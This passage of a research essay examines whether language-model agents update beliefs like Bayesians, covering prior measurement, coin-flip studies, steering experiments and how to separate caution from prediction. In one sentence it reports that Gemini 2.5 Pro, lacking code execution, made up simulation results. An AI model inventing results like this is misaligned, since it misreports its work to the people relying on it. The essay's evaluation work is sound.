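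The resulting prior looked similar to one found in people with the same method. For causes that produce an effect, it predicted GPT-4's other causal judgments slightly better than a flat prior did (a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.85). For causes that prevent an effect, its correlation was also higher (0.79 compared with 0.72), but its average error was slightly larger. Lu and colleagues had proposed that people's prior favors few and strong causes, and that prior had the lowest correlations in both cases.

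A tester could run the same procedure on fep by asking the agent how often fep shuts the line down and using the answer to generate the next set of runs. But the method assumes that the agent is roughly Bayesian, so a tester can't use its results to prove that it is.

A simpler test uses biased coins to measure both the prior and the updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models about a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favored heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, though 100 still weren't enough to match the coin's bias fully.

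Gupta and colleagues conclude that most errors came from poor priors rather than faulty updating, but their own results cast some doubt on this. To fit the models' predictions over 100 flips, they had to assume that each new flip cut the weight of all earlier flips to between 31% and 91% of its previous value, depending on the model. At 31%, the whole history never counts for more than about 1.4 flips, and at 91%, about 11. The coin's bias changed halfway through, so some forgetting was useful, but a model that forgets this quickly would lose most of the evidence in a 20-run log.

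Forgetting also makes the two weights depend on how the evidence arrives. Suppose an agent halves its current log-odds before adding each new round of single tests. After three rounds, its original prior has a weight of one eighth and the first round a weight of one quarter. Its belief in the pair cannot pass 96%, however many rounds it sees. The same agent could reach a higher figure if it read all the rounds at once. Kawada and Kellis predicted this kind of order effect from their model and found it when they gave models two messages in a row.

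### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

If in-context learning is Bayesian, a single prior should explain an agent's answers about many different logs. If it isn't, the agent may have no single prior to measure.

The theoretical case for viewing in-context learning as Bayesian inference is strongest for simplified models and tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into the gap between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. This uncertainty shrinks as the predictor sees more examples, so a wrong prediction after a few runs doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly.

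In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called the martingale property. If an agent puts the chance of a shutdown tomorrow at 30%, the forecasts it might make after tonight's run must also average 30%, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. Otherwise it expects to change its mind in a particular direction, and should have done so already. Language models violated this property in three experiments, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

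That rules out exact Bayesian updating in those models, but they could still approximate it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that models behave like Bayesians on average over different orders of the same examples but not for any one order. *Position* (2026) argues that the two sides have partly been studying different things. Bayesian inference is well defined in a controlled experiment, but it is often unclear what the right Bayesian answer is for a pretrained model with a realistic prompt.

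A larger model may update its beliefs more consistently and still change them by the wrong amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently, but models of all sizes changed their beliefs too little. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of coin flips. The smaller models often changed their beliefs too little, while the larger ones often changed them too much, predicting probabilities near 0% or 100% when the evidence supported more moderate ones.

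Reasoning makes a much bigger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented sets of eight protein types and told models the prior for each type and how likely each experimental result was. The models chose experiments and updated their beliefs after each one. When they had to answer immediately, their final probability for the correct type was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal learner's. With reasoning turned on, the newer models calculated almost exactly the right probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal learner.

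In a harder version that no simple formula could solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

On current evidence, models often break Bayes' rule when they answer immediately, but good ones can apply it when they can work through the calculation first. However, Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior and the likelihoods as numbers. An agent on the production line has to supply its own, so it could calculate perfectly from a prior that is badly wrong.

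### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In 2023, Pan and colleagues used random and arbitrary labels to distinguish recognising a known task from learning a new one. The two-weight model describes recognition well, because evidence raises the odds of a rule the agent already considers possible. It doesn't apply to a rule the agent hasn't considered until the agent adds it to its hypothesis space.

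Ordinary updating can produce a sudden improvement, so the improvement alone doesn't show that anything else happened. Suppose an agent initially gives a rule odds of 1 to 10,000, and each example doubles those odds. After ten examples, the agent gives the rule only a 9% chance, so it seems to have learned almost nothing. After seven more, it gives the rule a 93% chance.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers typical of an unusual personality, such as a narcissist. The model's own answers changed slowly at first and then rapidly, as they would if each example added to the log-odds of that personality, with later examples adding a little less. The pattern was similar when the researchers gave the model financial news with the labels for positive, neutral and negative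 swapped. The model had to learn this new pairing, but its learning curve looked like that for a rule to which it already gave a low probability, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is recognizing a familiar rule or learning a new one.

A tester can give one copy of the agent a list of possible rules that includes the true one, and give another copy only the log. If only the first copy identifies the true rule, the second probably hadn't considered it. If neither does, the agent may be giving too little weight to the evidence or too low a prior to the rule.

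The key-and-hammer models show how broadly a model can apply what it learns in training. Of 210 reinforcement learning runs with rare switching, the model learned to switch on all nine kinds of obstacle in 53 and on none in 138. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule of trying the other tool after repeated failures. But the original games contained occasional examples of that rule, so here too the model may have recognized something it already knew.

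### Evidence from inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also change its internal activations and test whether its behavior shifts as it would if its prior had changed. Bigelow and colleagues added a vector associated with a personality to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. This shifted the log-odds of answers matching that personality by about the same amount however many examples the model had seen, as a change in the prior should. Their formula predicted the combined effects of steering and examples with an average correlation of 0.98.

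The constant shift produced by steering supports treating prior and evidence as separate terms, but it doesn't identify the model's actual prior, which Bigelow and colleagues estimated from the same behavior they were explaining. A preference for one answer would also produce a constant shift, even if the model's beliefs hadn't changed. The effect weakened when the added vector was too large, and steering had no clear effect in some models.

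Researchers can also find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. Kawada and Kellis could read from Llama's activations whether it had judged a proposed answer to be valid. Changing that signal had almost no effect on Llama's answer, though the same kind of change did affect Gemma's. In logic puzzles, when models had been asked to check a proposed answer and had correctly rejected it, they still went on to adopt it 93% to 100% of the time. An agent might likewise contain a signal for "dax and fep clash" but not use it when choosing. A causal test would change the signal and check whether the agent's choice about fep changes too.

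A model's attention to part of its input isn't a good substitute for the evidence weight either. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's attention to a group of coin flips and how accurately it updated.

### Prompts, choices and caution

A prior measured with one prompt may differ from the one the agent uses with another. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. When they asked in separate conversations, for almost every model and probability rule, over half of the 30 sets of answers broke the rule. When they asked within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of sets and Gemma-4-31B in only one set. A tester who measures the prior in a separate conversation could therefore mistake this inconsistency for an effect of the log.

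Asking the question in the same conversation can alert the agent to danger, so the tester should also run some copies without it. Averaging over several wordings and run orders reduces the effect of any one prompt.

The beliefs an agent states can differ from those its actions imply. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) measured both while models searched for good experimental conditions. A second model estimated the stated beliefs from the models' reasoning, and the researchers inferred the implied beliefs from the experiments the models proposed. The results ruled out models being stuck on their priors, and most of the prior belief seemed to disappear in the first update. A model that drops its prior this quickly would look like a good learner on a hazard its prior had missed, but it might also abandon a correct warning after one lucky run.

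Caution is the hardest of these influences to separate from belief. Suppose a clean run gains an hour and a shutdown loses an hour, so an agent should decline fep if the odds of a shutdown are above 1 to 1. A cautious agent that treats a shutdown as five times as bad as stated will decline when the odds are above 1 to 5. An agent that accepts the stated loss but believes the odds of a shutdown are five times as high will make the same choices. If every run has the same stakes, a regression on those choices can't distinguish the two agents.

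*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) points out a similar problem with people, who may seem to overreact to evidence when they are just optimistic or pessimistic about the outcome. In an experiment, participants estimated the share of red balls in an urn by reporting how likely they thought each possible share was, which gave more information than a single estimate. Under a model with only two weights, participants appeared to overreact to new draws and neglect their priors. When the model also allowed for preferences, streaks and other influences, the overreaction disappeared for the group as a whole, but the neglect of priors remained.

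A tester can help distinguish caution from prediction on the production line by asking the agent to bet on whether a simulated line will shut down, with the same reward for a correct answer either way. If the agent bets that the simulated line won't shut down but declines to connect fep on the real line, it is acting out of caution rather than a prediction of harm.
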